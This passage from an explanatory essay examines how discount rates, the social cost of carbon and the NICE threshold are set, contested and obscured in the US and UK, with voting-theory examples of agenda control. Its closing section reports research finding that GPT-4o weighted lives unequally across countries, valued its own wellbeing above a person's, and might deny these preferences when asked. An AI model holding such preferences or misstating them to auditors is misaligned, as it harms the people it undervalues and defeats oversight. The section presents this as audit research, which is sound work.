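| δ = 0%, η = 1 | 2% | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| δ = 0%, η = 0 | 0% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| δ = 3%, η = 1.5 | 6% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Each package beats the one above it by two votes to one. If the chair starts with the first and calls three votes in this order, parliament adopts the last, even though all three parties prefer the first. A chair who wants a high rate could get 6% this way without changing anyone's preferences or miscounting a vote.

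In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) proved that when voters prefer options closer to their favourite, a chair can find a series of majority votes that leads from any package to any other, unless the voters' favourites are arranged with rare symmetry around a central voter. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) extended the result to much more general preferences and noted that the votes may end at a package that everyone likes less than some alternative.

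Majority voting is usually less chaotic than the theorem suggests. To control the outcome, the chair has to know every voter's preferences, and the voters have to choose honestly at each step without anticipating the next one. Feld, Grofman and Miller found further limits on agenda control by studying the "yolk", a circle near the centre of voters' opinions. It is the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half of the voters' favourites on either side. A single majority vote can move the outcome away from the centre by at most the yolk's diameter. Miller expects the yolk to be fairly small in most cases, so a chair who wanted an extreme package would need a long series of strange proposals. Three parties with widely separated views are unusually easy to manipulate.

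A larger required majority also helps. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, give conditions under which no alternative can win 64% of the vote against the mean voter's favourite. Under those conditions, a parliament that adopted the mean voter's favourite and required 64% to change it would be safe from McKelvey's cycles. But it would still have to find the mean, and voters can shift a mean by exaggerating, as the party that wanted 3% did.

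### Preferences that are not single-peaked

Taking the median can fail to prevent manipulation even when people vote on only one number, because their preferences over that number may not be single-peaked, particularly if they care about its effects.

For example, the lobby that wants the flood barrier but opposes the carbon rule gets both at rates below 2.3%, neither above 3%, and only the rule in between. The middle range is therefore the worst for it, whichever end it likes best. Economists call preferences single-dipped when they have one worst point and improve in both directions away from it. In *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023), the standard application is the location of public facilities. People who want a school near their home have single-peaked preferences over its location, while people who want a rubbish dump as far away as possible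 have single-dipped ones.

Votes on η could have the same problem, because Prest and colleagues found that the income-weighted social cost of carbon follows a U-shaped curve as η rises. They did not study voting, so this is an inference from their curve. Somebody who wants a high carbon cost will favour both ends of the scale over the middle. In the simplified case with one rich and one poor victim, damage counts as $2.00 million at η = 0, $1.52 million at η = 1 and $1.92 million at η = 2, so that person ranks these values 0, 2, 1.

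Suppose two other voters report 1 and 2. If the campaigner honestly reports 0, the median is 1, the campaigner's last choice. Reporting 2 instead raises the median to 2 and the damage figure to $1.92 million. The campaigner does better by misreporting, so the median rule is no longer strategyproof.

One voter whose preferences are not single-peaked can also bring back the chair's power over the agenda. For example, three voters might rank the values (0, 2, 1), (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 2), from best to worst. Only the first voter's preferences are not single-peaked, yet 0 beats 2, 2 beats 1 and 1 beats 0, each by two votes to one. Whichever value the chair holds back for the final vote will win.

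Someone who wants a low carbon cost has single-peaked preferences that peak near η = 0.8, so only the other side has a reason to lie. Parliament could remove that reason by limiting ballots to values between 1 and 2, which Prest and colleagues call typical. In the simplified case, damage only rises within that range, so both sides would have single-peaked preferences. But the limits would exclude the value that opponents of climate policy like best, so the two sides would probably fight over the limits instead.

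### Voting on the rate or the price

A defender of the parameter view could reply that people should vote on the result they care about. If Red, Blue and Green vote directly on the discount rate, they report 4%, 4% and 0%. The median is 4%, so neither Red nor Blue has to lie. Border and Jordan's work gives this reply some support. They observe that describing the options differently can make numbers that interact in a voter's preferences separable, and they leave open how much of the difficulty comes from voters seeing the issues in different ways. If all voters care only about the discount rate, the ballot should ask for that number.

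People may also agree on a discount rate more easily than on the ethics behind it. According to *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024), Millner showed in 2020 that planners who disagree about all the usual ethical inputs can still agree on the long-run rate.

But a rate of 4% does not determine how much weight to give the poor. Red's η of 2 would give far more weight to a poor person's losses than to a rich person's, while Blue's η of 0 would count them equally. If the parties hold a second vote on η, the median is 0 and Blue gets everything it wanted, so Red would have a reason to lie in the first vote.

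The rate would also go out of date. If economists cut their growth forecast from 2% to 1%, Red's parameters imply a rate of 2% instead of 4%, while Blue's still imply 4% and Green's still imply 0%, so the median falls from 4% to 2%. Parliament would have to vote again or keep a rate that most of its members no longer want. A formula with agreed parameters would adjust without another vote.

Voting on the carbon price itself would deal with the U-shaped curve. Someone who wants a high price would no longer have two favourite regions on the scale, and most people's preferences over the price are probably single-peaked. But a carbon price doesn't apply to pensions, flood barriers or hospitals, so each would need its own vote, and lobbies could again seek a different standard for each. The ethical theory would also have no part in setting the price. Parliament would be aggregating preferences,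 and only the median rule would protect it from tactical voting.

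## Two government contests over a single number

Officials and ministers usually set numbers like these without a vote. American administrations have argued for decades over the discount rate for regulations, and more recently over the social cost of carbon, which depends on that rate. In 2025 the British government came under pressure to raise its cost-effectiveness threshold, the most the National Health Service (NHS) will normally pay for one extra year of healthy life. Both governments had chosen their methods and published the numbers long before, so these contests resemble the ones that defenders of a fixed theory have in mind.

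### The American discount rate

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, tells federal agencies how to compare a regulation's costs and benefits. The legal news site Mondaq explains in *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) that the duty to make these comparisons comes mainly from executive orders. OMB can therefore change the discount rate by issuing new guidance.

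OMB's first guidelines set the discount rate at 10%. It lowered the rate to 7% in 1992, according to *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026). In 2003 it issued Circular A-4, which gave agencies two default rates, 3% and 7%.

Those defaults lasted for 20 years despite criticism from experts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine advised the government in 2017 that the 2003 guidance did not deal adequately with effects far in the future.

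President Biden ordered a review of the guidance on his first day in office, in January 2021, and OMB published a draft in April 2023. Anyone could comment for 74 days, and OMB received 4,498 submissions (OMB, 2023). An outside contractor picked nine peer reviewers after inviting public nominations.

The draft had a default rate of 1.7%, based on the return on government debt. Cordes, one of the reviewers, thought this figure falsely precise and objected that it drew on years when monetary policy had kept interest rates unusually low. He suggested rounding it to 2%, or using 3% as the default, with 2% and 4% or 5% as alternatives. *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* reports that the final version, of 9 November 2023, had a default of 2.0%. That small change cuts the present value of $1 million of damage in 100 years from about $185,000 to $138,000.

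Commenters had less effect on the ethical choices. Cordes opposed the income weights because a weighted total mixes efficiency with fairness. He wanted agencies to publish unweighted totals first and leave the weighting to politicians. OMB kept the weights as an option and kept its advice that agencies could sometimes count effects on foreigners in their main analysis. Several industry groups wanted a separate figure for Americans in every case. OMB refused, because such a figure would sometimes be inaccurate or too expensive to produce, and changed only the wording.

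The new guidance applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to most final rules from 1 January 2025, according to an earlier version of the same comparison by the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023). On 31 January 2025, eleven days after returning to office, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). It mainly requires agencies to identify ten regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one. In one sentence near the end, Trump told OMB's director to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the one from 2003, without first asking for comments or peer review.

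The revision took almost three years to complete, and it applied to most final rules for one month. The flood barrier that breaks even at 2.3% would have passed at the default rate during that month, but it fails at both of the 2003 rates.

In the same order, Trump complained that ordinary people struggle to understand regulation because so much of it is in memoranda and guidance documents that do not go through the usual rule-making procedure. Circular A-4 is also a guidance document, which helps explain how he could revoke it so quickly.

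### The price of a tonne of carbon

The social cost of carbon changed more often. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to use it after a federal court ruled on vehicle fuel-efficiency standards in 2008. The Obama administration then set up a working group to give all agencies the same figures, and the group published its first set in 2010.

Every president since has changed them. Trump disbanded the group in 2017, and his EPA produced much lower figures by counting only damage inside the United States and using the 2003 discount rates. Biden restored the group in 2021. In 2023 his EPA published estimates based on newer research and lower discount rates, the best known of which was $190 a tonne.

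A hypothetical rule that costs $300 million and avoids 10 million tonnes of emissions illustrates how these changes could affect a decision. The social costs in the table come from the Congressional Research Service.

| Year | Who set the figure | Social cost per tonne | Net benefit of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Obama's working group | $50 | $200 million |
| 2019 | Trump's EPA | $1 to $8 | −$290 million to −$220 million |
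| 2021 | Biden's working group | $89 | $590 million |
| 2023 | Biden's EPA | $140 to $380 | $1.1 billion to $3.5 billion |
| 2025 | Trump's OMB | No figure | −$300 million, with the avoided emissions left unpriced |

The figures are only roughly comparable, because they use prices from different years and all except those from 2019 are for a tonne emitted in 2030. But the rule passes under both Democratic presidents and fails in both of Trump's terms.

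The discount rate explains only part of this. The 2019 figures were low partly because the EPA had excluded harm to foreigners, which is a structural choice and not a parameter. At the same 2.5% discount rate, the estimate rose by more than half, from $89 in 2021 to $140 in 2023. The $380 estimate uses a 1.5% rate.

On 20 January 2025, Trump disbanded the working group again and withdrew its estimates. He also told the EPA to consider dropping the calculation from federal decisions. On 5 May, OMB's acting head of regulatory policy, Jeffrey Clark, sent instructions to agencies. *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025) said that the government would no longer maintain a common figure and that agencies would have "few to none" occasions to put a price on emissions. An agency required by law to consider emissions should do the minimum. If a court required an agency to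 measure them, the agency should report quantities without converting them into money.

Clark argued that dollar figures would mislead the public because the calculation was so uncertain. The uncertainties he listed included the discount rate, future economic growth, and whether human emissions were changing the climate. The economist Michael Greenstone, who helped establish the measure in government, replied that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy, as Friedman reported in the *New York Times*.

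Economists are unsure of the figure, and the GIVE model's 90% range is wide even at a single discount rate. This uncertainty is a better reason to publish a range than to publish nothing. When analysts leave climate damage out of a total that includes a rule's costs, they in effect count the damage as zero, even if they list the tonnes of emissions beside the total.

Clark had also planned for resistance from the courts. He wrote that he knew of no Supreme Court decision requiring agencies to put a money value on emissions. If a lower appeals court did require it, he wrote, agencies should consult the Department of Justice about "nonacquiescence", a doctrine under which the government declines to treat such a ruling as binding in other cases. A court had started the official use of the number in 2008, but courts could do little to protect a particular value because no statute set one.

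The administration soon went beyond the number. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing two other pollutants, fine particles and ozone, while still counting what the rules cost industry. Hirji reports in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits in setting air pollution rules* that the agency promised to keep considering those benefits in other ways. In February it reversed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for most federal climate rules, according to Fair Observer's *Undoing the Endangerment Finding* (2026). In October it decided to rescind limits on methane leaks from oil and gas production. Zycher (2026), in *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation*, expected lawsuits.

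The figure is still used outside the federal government. In October 2026, Virginia's governor included the social cost of carbon in a new energy plan, as Pope reports in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?* (2026).

These later steps weaken the case that a contest over parameters will stay limited to the parameters. In the United States, one side changed the number, then stopped using it, and then removed the rules that the number had helped to justify.

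### The British threshold

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS in England on which new medicines to fund. It measures their benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year of perfect health. It then divides a medicine's extra cost by the extra QALYs it brings and compares the result with the threshold.

Suppose a medicine costs £16,000 more per patient than current care and adds half a QALY. That is £32,000 per QALY, so it would normally fail at a limit of £30,000 and pass at £35,000. The company could also meet the lower limit by cutting the extra cost to £15,000.

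When the government founded NICE in 1999, it did not specify a threshold. NICE adopted a range of £20,000 to £30,000 in 2004. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025), the range reflected the past decisions of NICE's committees and was a pragmatic compromise between affordability and access. Only NICE's board could change the range, and only for reasons connected with health and social care, and it did not change it for more than 20 years.

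On 1 December 2025 the government announced that the range would rise to £25,000–£35,000 as part of a deal with the United States. In return, British medicines would enter the US free of tariffs for at least three years. Britain also promised to raise the share of national income it spends on new medicines from 0.3% to 0.6% within ten years, and to limit the rebates companies pay to the NHS.

On the same day, NICE (2025) also announced that it would adopt new weights for health-related quality of life, based on a survey of thousands of members of the public. Whether a medicine passes therefore depends on these weights as well as the threshold, and the weights come from aggregating people's judgments.

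Ministers had agreed to change a number they had no legal power to change. Eight days later they proposed regulations to give themselves that power. The proposal also removed NICE's duty to consult on changes to its procedures that followed from a minister's direction.

### The consultation and Parliament

The government consulted on the proposal for five weeks and received 203 complete responses. The Department of Health and Social Care reports in *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) that 155 respondents, or 76%, opposed removing NICE's duty to consult. Opposition was similar across groups, at 79% of organisations, 76% of professionals and 72% of other individuals.

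The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages don't measure national opinion. The department also asked whether the new power should extend only to the standard threshold. 57% disagreed, but the percentage alone doesn't show which way they wanted the government to move. In their written answers, some opposed giving ministers any power, while others, including many businesses, wanted ministers to have more. Some respondents asked for a power to change the discount rate NICE uses.

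The government went ahead with both changes. It argued that the threshold determines how much of the health budget should go to new medicines, which is a matter for elected ministers, so NICE could not meaningfully consult on it. NICE could still ask for views on how to apply a new threshold, and had begun doing so in January.

That reply answers the objection to removing the duty, if one accepts that ministers should set the number. But ministers had not consulted on the number either. They asked the public only about the power to set it, after promising the United States a particular range.

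Parliament had little influence. Ministers used the negative procedure, under which regulations become law when a minister signs them and remain law unless either house votes to annul them within a limited period, usually 40 days. Ministers signed the regulations on 2 March 2026, and they took effect on 24 March. NICE began using the new range on 31 March, four months after the announcement.

Two parliamentary committees criticised the regulations, according to UK Parliament's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026 Work package* (2026). A Lords committee found that the government had not explained its aims clearly enough. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, which checks the legal quality of regulations, found an "unusual or unexpected use" of the power to make them, though this finding had no legal effect. The joint committee reached that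 finding only four times among the 1,324 instruments it examined in the 2024–26 session, according to its report *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments*.

In April, 38 members of the Commons signed a motion to annul the regulations, as UK Parliament's *Health and Social Care* (2026) records. The period for objections ended on 27 April without a vote, and the motion lapsed two days later when the parliamentary session ended. A new motion in June attracted 18 signatures. Campaigners took the first step towards a court challenge in May. By August they had filed it, alleging an unlawful power grab, according to Salud y Fármacos (2026), a non-profit that follows medicines policy.

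### Patients who gain and patients who lose

NICE already recommended 91% of the medicines it evaluated, or about 70 a year. It expects the new range to add three to five medicines or new uses of medicines each year. The UK government's *NHS patients and British businesses to benefit from historic changes to medicines* (2026) reports that NICE had approved two cancer medicines under the new range by early April. The industry's trade association estimated in November that 15,000 patients a year could benefit, as Marshall reports in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (2026).

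Other patients would lose out, since the government has promised no new money. An article published by Bangor University cites evidence that a threshold of about £13,000 would give better value, because the NHS can produce a year of healthy life for roughly that much elsewhere. If so, spending £32 million on the medicine in the example would give its users 1,000 QALYs and take about 2,460 from everyone else. If a QALY elsewhere cost £25,000, the change would still reduce health overall, but the net loss would be 280 QALYs instead of about 1,460.

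A higher threshold can also raise the price of medicines that would have passed anyway. A company whose medicine adds half a QALY could charge up to £15,000 more than current care costs under a £30,000 limit, and up to £17,500 more under a £35,000 limit. If it charged the maximum, the NHS would pay an extra £2,500 per patient for the same health gain. The effect on the budget could be much larger than the cost of three to five additional medicines.

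Estimates of the total cost vary widely. In a Commons debate on 30 June 2026, reproduced by Westminster Brief, one MP cited the government's figure of about £1 billion over the current spending period and a House of Commons Library estimate that the cost could reach £14 billion a year by 2036. Another MP cited an Institute for Fiscal Studies figure of £9 billion. MPs also quoted estimates of 229,000 and 330,000 additional deaths by 2036, and a Nuffield Trust calculation that the NHS would produce 340,000 fewer QALYs in 2035.

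Most of these figures cover the whole deal, including the spending target and the smaller rebates, and the threshold's share of them is unknown. They also depend on how much health the NHS gives up for each pound it spends on medicines, which economists dispute. The tariff exemption also has some value, since British medicines worth at least £5 billion a year go to the United States.

The government has not published its own assessment of the new threshold. In March 2026, the health minister Zubir Ahmed told Parliament in *Drugs* (2026) that there were no plans to do so, because some of the information was commercially sensitive. Earlier, when the government proposed the new power, it gave no figure for the costs because these would arise only when a minister used the power. The public has therefore seen no official estimate of what other patients lose under the new threshold.

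### Elected control or capture

The British government describes the change as an increase in democratic control. This is a serious argument, because someone has to divide public money between new medicines, other health care and the rest of the economy, and NICE's board is neither elected nor allowed to consider trade. The old range largely codified earlier decisions and was hardly a scientific finding. Samantha Roberts, then NICE's chief executive, agreed that the government should decide how much to spend on health. In *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, the Office of Health Economics also says that elected ministers should arguably set a number that reflects society's priorities.

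Campaigners against the deal think drug companies and President Trump used their leverage to force Britain to change the number. In *The US pharma deal is a crime against UK healthcare* (New Statesman, 2026), they accuse the companies of withholding £2 billion of investment from Britain while Trump threatened tariffs, until the government gave in. They add that loopholes would have spared most British medicines from the tariffs anyway. The UK government says patient groups had long been calling for a change.

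The order of events favours the campaigners. British ministers agreed the threshold's value with another country before they sought the power to control it. They have not published evidence for the range, and the Office of Health Economics asked whether there was any. A government that wanted control of the threshold for its own sake would probably have taken the power first, then gathered evidence and chosen a value.

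But capture and elected control can coexist. British voters can remove the ministers who accepted the deal, but not the people who pressed for it. Some MPs also supported the deal on its merits. One, a pharmacist, told the Commons that Britain underpays for medicines and that its low prices have damaged supply. Under Baum's broad definition, the pressure was manipulation even if the deal had merit, since it shifted the number towards what the companies wanted. Whether it was harmful depends on the disputed effects.

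The same two readings apply to the United States. Trump won an election and used a power that any president has over OMB. Democratic staff of a Senate committee argue in *The Billion Dollar Deal* (2026) that the fossil fuel industry bought his policies. They allege that in April 2024 he asked oil and gas executives for $1 billion in exchange for tax breaks and deregulation, and that the industry gave hundreds of millions. The report is partisan, and the administration largely refused to cooperate with the investigation. Even if the allegation is true, the donations may not explain the change in the carbon figure, because Trump had already cut it to between $1 and $8 in his first term.

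The 2023 guidance was not free of politics either. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, credited OMB with a good-faith effort, but its *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget* pointed out that the discount rate is a normative policy choice by the analyst. Biden's officials invited far more scrutiny than Trump's did, but they too could set the final number without a vote in Congress.

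### How the numbers did on the five tests

| Test | US discount rate and carbon cost | UK threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to manipulation | Low against a president, higher against others | High until 2025, probably lower since |
| Detectability of changes | High | High for the number, low for its costs |
| Stability | Good for the discount rate until 2023, poor for the carbon cost | Good until 2026 |
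| Correction of errors | Fast if the president agrees, but just as easy to undo | Slow until 2026, now fast in law but tied to a trade deal |
| A say for those affected | Some in 2023, none in 2025 | Almost none on the number itself |

Drug companies had resented NICE since its foundation, according to the campaigners, but the threshold stayed the same for two decades. It changed only under the threat of tariffs from the world's largest economy. The next change could be easier to obtain, because a lobby now has to persuade only the health secretary, who can direct NICE without new regulations. NICE put the new range into effect a week after ministers gained this power.

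The British government expects changes to be very infrequent. That may be optimistic, since the tariff exemption is guaranteed only until January 2029, when the United States could ask for more. American discount rates also looked stable until they changed twice in 15 months. OMB sets rates more routinely for other purposes, such as deciding whether to lease or buy. It updates those rates using the interest and inflation assumptions in the federal budget, most recently in March 2026, but does not allow agencies to use them for regulations (OMB 2026).

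Being able to change a number quickly makes it easier both to correct errors and to introduce them. If 2% was the right discount rate, Trump reintroduced an error in a day, and a future president could remove it just as fast. In Britain, ministers could now lower the threshold quickly if the higher range turned out to cause too many deaths. But that would go against their agreement with the United States, so the tariffs might return.

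The people with the most at stake had little influence in either country. Most victims of climate damage live abroad or will live in the future, and Trump's OMB reinstated guidance that focuses on effects within the United States. The British patients who will lose care to pay for new medicines can't easily object, because nobody knows who they will be. Patients waiting for a particular medicine, however, know what they stand to gain, and its manufacturer has a strong incentive to help them campaign for it.

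Neither contest shows whether aggregation would have done better. Courts, state senates or voters blocked several of the new maps in the redistricting fights, while nobody had yet blocked the 2025 return to the old discount rates or the new British threshold. But a district map and a discount rate differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison. These two numbers also attract attention because powerful people fought over them. A random sample of official parameters might include many that nobody has tried to change.

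It is also hard to tell how many decisions the numbers changed. An administration willing to reverse the endangerment finding would probably have repealed many climate rules even if the carbon price had stayed at $190. In Britain, a government that faced the same threat but did not control the threshold might have offered the drug companies larger payments or lower rebates instead.

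## Whether affected people can see and check the numbers

The argument for a fixed theory relies on people being able to inspect its numbers. Officials usually promise only to publish them, as when a ministry prints "δ = 1.5%" in a technical annex. People also have to understand the number, and few readers will realise that at this rate a unit of welfare in 50 years counts for less than half of one today. They have to notice changes too. If the ministry raises the rate to 2.5% in the next edition, which cuts the weight to 29%, only somebody who compares the two editions will find out. Finally, an auditor has to be able to confirm that the ministry's software uses the printed rate.

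### Do published numbers restrain officials?

The legal scholar Eric Posner argued in *Controlling Agencies with Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2001) that cost-benefit analysis makes agencies easier to oversee. An agency knows more about its own rules than the president does, so it can exaggerate the benefits of a rule it wants for other reasons. If it has to present a calculation in a standard form, the president's staff can check it. Posner's aim was to give elected officials more power over agencies, and he did not expect this to make every rule efficient. Cass Sunstein, also a legal scholar, made a psychological argument in *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2000). People worry about dangers they can easily picture and overlook others, and a full list of costs and benefits draws their attention to the ones they overlooked.

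Outsiders can use the figures too. Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation* describes cost-benefit analysis as a tool for the public to hold the government accountable. Suppose an agency proposes a $900 million rule that would prevent 100 deaths. If it values each death prevented at $10 million, the benefits exceed the cost by $100 million. A critic who thinks $8 million is the right value can show in one line that the benefits are only $800 million, so the rule fails.

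In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials adopt strict calculation when outsiders distrust them, because it makes their decisions look impersonal. The US Army Corps of Engineers developed elaborate cost-benefit methods for its dams and waterways while powerful opponents and rival agencies were challenging its projects. French state engineers were more secure and could rely more openly on their own judgement. Heinzerling and Ackerman, the critics of cost-benefit analysis from the opening section, argue that putting a price on a life or a forest already means taking a political position, however carefully the analyst does the sums.

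Zito Guerriero and colleagues make a similar complaint about the social cost of carbon. Climate policy creates winners and losers, so anyone who calls a policy "optimal" has weighed the winners' interests against the losers'. Calling the result value-neutral makes a political question look technical. For example, many studies value a death by what people in that country would pay to reduce their risk of dying. Richer people can pay more, so by one calculation a death in Ireland counts as much as 76 in Niger. The analysts never had to choose that number, because it follows from a method that sounds like a neutral report of what people want. The EPA has used this approach. Valuing every life at the world average instead raises one estimate of the social cost of carbon from $237 to $380 a tonne.

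Both accounts could be right because they concern different readers of the numbers. Posner considers a president with a staff of economists, while Porter and the other critics are concerned with a public that sees only the result. The president's budget office could use a published calculation to restrain an agency, even if a farmer in Niger could learn nothing from it.

### What 515 studies show their readers

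Economists are probably the readers best able to check these numbers, but their own studies have become less informative about them. Zito Guerriero and colleagues examined 515 studies that made original estimates of the social cost of carbon. In the 2000s, about 60% of studies gave results at more than one discount rate, so readers could see how much the rate mattered. Around half of recent studies use only one. (The review puts the share at "nearly half" in its introduction and at more than half, for 2015 to 2025, in its main text.)

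A study that uses one discount rate usually publishes it. But a reader who sees only a cost of $80 a tonne at 3% would have to rerun the model to learn that it gives $308 at 1.5%.

Income weights, which can raise the estimated cost of carbon about eightfold, have almost disappeared from recent studies. Researchers stopped using them one study at a time, so there was no single decision for newspapers to report.

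The usual defence for leaving out the weights is that a policy is efficient if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. The economist Amartya Sen replied that this test is redundant if the winners do compensate the losers, because then everyone gains, and unacceptable if they don't, because a policy can then pass while imposing losses on some people for the benefit of others. An author who reports unweighted dollars takes a side in that argument, perhaps without knowing it.

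The review counts studies without weighting them by influence, though one government estimate can matter more than a hundred papers. Holding the discount rate fixed might also be reasonable in a specialist paper on coral reefs. Still, if half of the experts' papers don't show how the rate affects their results, ordinary readers have little chance of working it out.

### A new rate on a help page

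COBRA is an EPA tool that estimates the health and economic benefits of reducing air pollution. Its default discount rate was 2%, from the 2023 guidance that President Trump revoked. On 30 September 2025 the EPA edited the tool's question-and-answer page to tell staff to use 3% and 7% instead, and removed a link to the 2023 guidance. EDGI, a group that monitors federal websites, revealed the change in *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* by comparing copies of the page from 25 September and 6 October.

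The EPA published the new rates, and the change followed openly from the president's order. But readers of the page in October could no longer follow a link to the guidance behind the old rate. Without an earlier copy, they would have had trouble seeing what had changed.

EDGI also reports that the software's default remained 2% while the EPA worked on an update, and that staff had to enter the new rates by hand. If an analyst forgot, $1 million of health benefits ten years away would count as $820,000 instead of $744,000 at 3% or $508,000 at 7%. An outsider could not tell from the official rates which rate an analysis had used. This was probably an untidy transition and not an attempt to mislead, since the old default favours the environmental rules that the administration wanted to weaken. Still, the official rates and the default differed even in a simple program with one visible setting.

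### A decision in a turbine rule

The EPA's January 2026 decision to stop putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone was harder to find. It appears 54 pages into a rule on gas turbine emissions, in the explanatory preamble (page 1964 of that year's Federal Register, the government's official journal).

EPA argued that its past estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". This is a fair criticism of the method, because analysts had often multiplied each ton of pollution by a national average benefit, although a ton released near a city harms more people than one released in a desert. The agency promised to have outside experts review any new method, and to keep reporting tons of emissions until it was confident enough in its models to put a dollar value on the health effects again.

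But EPA did not hold the costs to the same standard. It gave the discount rate as an example of uncertainty in the health estimates, yet it discounted the costs to industry at 3% and 7% and reported them in dollars. In the accompanying economic analysis, EPA (2026) wrote that it did not know how many companies would build a certain type of efficient turbine, so it assumed two to four every five years and reported that the rule would save between $33.8 million and $87.0 million at a 3% discount rate. The agency could have given a range for health benefits in the same way.

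The missing figure mattered little for this rule. Summed over 2027 to 2032, the agency's yearly projections show that nitrogen oxide emissions could fall by 765 tons or rise by 220, a small change for a whole country. Leaving out such a figure could matter far more for later rules because, by the agency's own account, benefits from reducing fine particles and ozone had made up most or all of the priced benefits of many air regulations.

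Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reports that the EPA "quietly debuted" the approach in a preliminary text on its website. The approach became national news within days. *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved When Setting Rules on Air Pollution* (Joselow, 2026) revealed the plan in the *New York Times* on 12 January, using internal emails and documents. The newspaper also ran a headline saying that the agency had valued human life at "Zero Dollars".

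EPA head Lee Zeldin called the report dishonest, according to Irfan (2026). A spokesperson told reporters that not monetising a health effect was different from not considering or valuing it, according to Mediaite's *Trump’s EPA Chief Chews Out NY Times After Email Leak* (2026). Much of the criticism is also misdirected, according to Mondaq (2026). The law requires the EPA to base turbine limits on the best available technology, taking its cost into account, and a court ruled in 1973 that the agency need not fully compare that cost with the health benefits. The agency therefore had not set the limits by pricing lives at zero.

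The headline was closer to the truth about the economic analysis, which presents the rule as saving tens of millions of dollars and includes nothing for health in that total. A newspaper reader could easily have noticed the change and still misunderstood which decisions it affected.

### Why some changes make headlines

The EPA put both the COBRA change and the turbine decision in obscure places, but only the turbine decision became a national story. This was partly because of a leak and partly because reporters could describe the decision as one about saving lives, whereas they would first have had to explain discounting in a story about COBRA.

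The same pattern appeared in 2003, when the EPA's analysis of President George W. Bush's plan for power-plant emissions included an alternative estimate that valued the life of someone over 70 at 37% less than a younger person's. Opponents called this the "senior death discount". Groups representing older people protested, and in May the agency's head, Christine Todd Whitman, announced that it would stop using the lower value. Mondaq mentions an earlier case from 1985, when the *Washington Post* asked "What's a Life Worth?" during a dispute over workplace safety.

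Other choices also reduce the weight of a life, in some cases by more, without causing an outcry on that scale.

| Choice | What one life counts for | Main critics |
|---|---|---|
| The 2003 value for people over 70 | 63% of a younger person's life | Older people's groups and the public |
| A 3% discount rate, for a life saved in 10 years | 74% of a life saved now | Mostly experts |
| A 7% discount rate, for a life saved in 10 years | 51% of a life saved now | Mostly experts |
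| Valuing deaths by what people can pay, for a life in Niger | About 1.3% of a life in Ireland | Mostly academics |

The discounting rows are simplified. Analysts often raise the value of a life as incomes grow, which offsets part of the discount, and economists distinguish between discounting money and discounting people. But official analyses had used the 7% rate since 1992, and it reduced the value of a life saved ten years later by more than the "senior death discount" reduced the value of an older person's life.

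Older Americans knew that the 2003 estimate was about them, and they had organisations and votes. The people whose lives a rule would save in ten years do not know that it would save them, and people in Niger cannot vote in American elections. The public seems to notice a number more because a reporter can say in a few words who loses than because of where officials publish it. An official who wanted to reduce the value placed on future lives would therefore attract less attention by raising the discount rate than by lowering the price of a life.

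Even when people notice a number, they do not always get it changed. The protests of 2003 succeeded, but the EPA published its turbine rule three days after the *Times* story with the decision still in it. The January decision still gives some support to Posner's argument, because a deregulating administration would have had less reason to remove published benefits if they had never constrained anyone. Critics of future air rules will now have a dollar figure for the costs but only tons for the benefits, so they cannot recalculate the net benefit without putting their own dollar value on each ton.

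### The values a trained model acts on

Anyone who opens COBRA can at least look up its discount rate. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, has no such setting. Its developer could write "use a δ of 0.1%" in its instructions, or reward answers that follow this rule during training, but the model's behaviour would still come from billions or trillions of learned numbers, none of which is δ.

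Auditors can still infer a model's values from its choices. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they preferred, requiring "A" or "B" as the answer. The researchers swapped the order of the options to cancel any habit of picking the first, then calculated the scores that best explained each model's choices. The larger models were highly consistent, with circular preferences (X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X) in fewer than 1% of the sampled trios.

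To measure how models trade lives against each other, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people in each outcome and fitted a curve:

score = a × ln(number of people) + b

The researchers used each group's curve to calculate how many people from one group scored the same as a given number from another. For GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, one Japanese life scored about the same as ten American lives, and the model's own wellbeing scored higher than a middle-class American's. The model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly, so an auditor who relied on its own account of its values could get the wrong answer.

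The ratio of ten is less solid than it looks. If two countries' curves are equally steep, then

exchange rate = e^(difference in b ÷ a)

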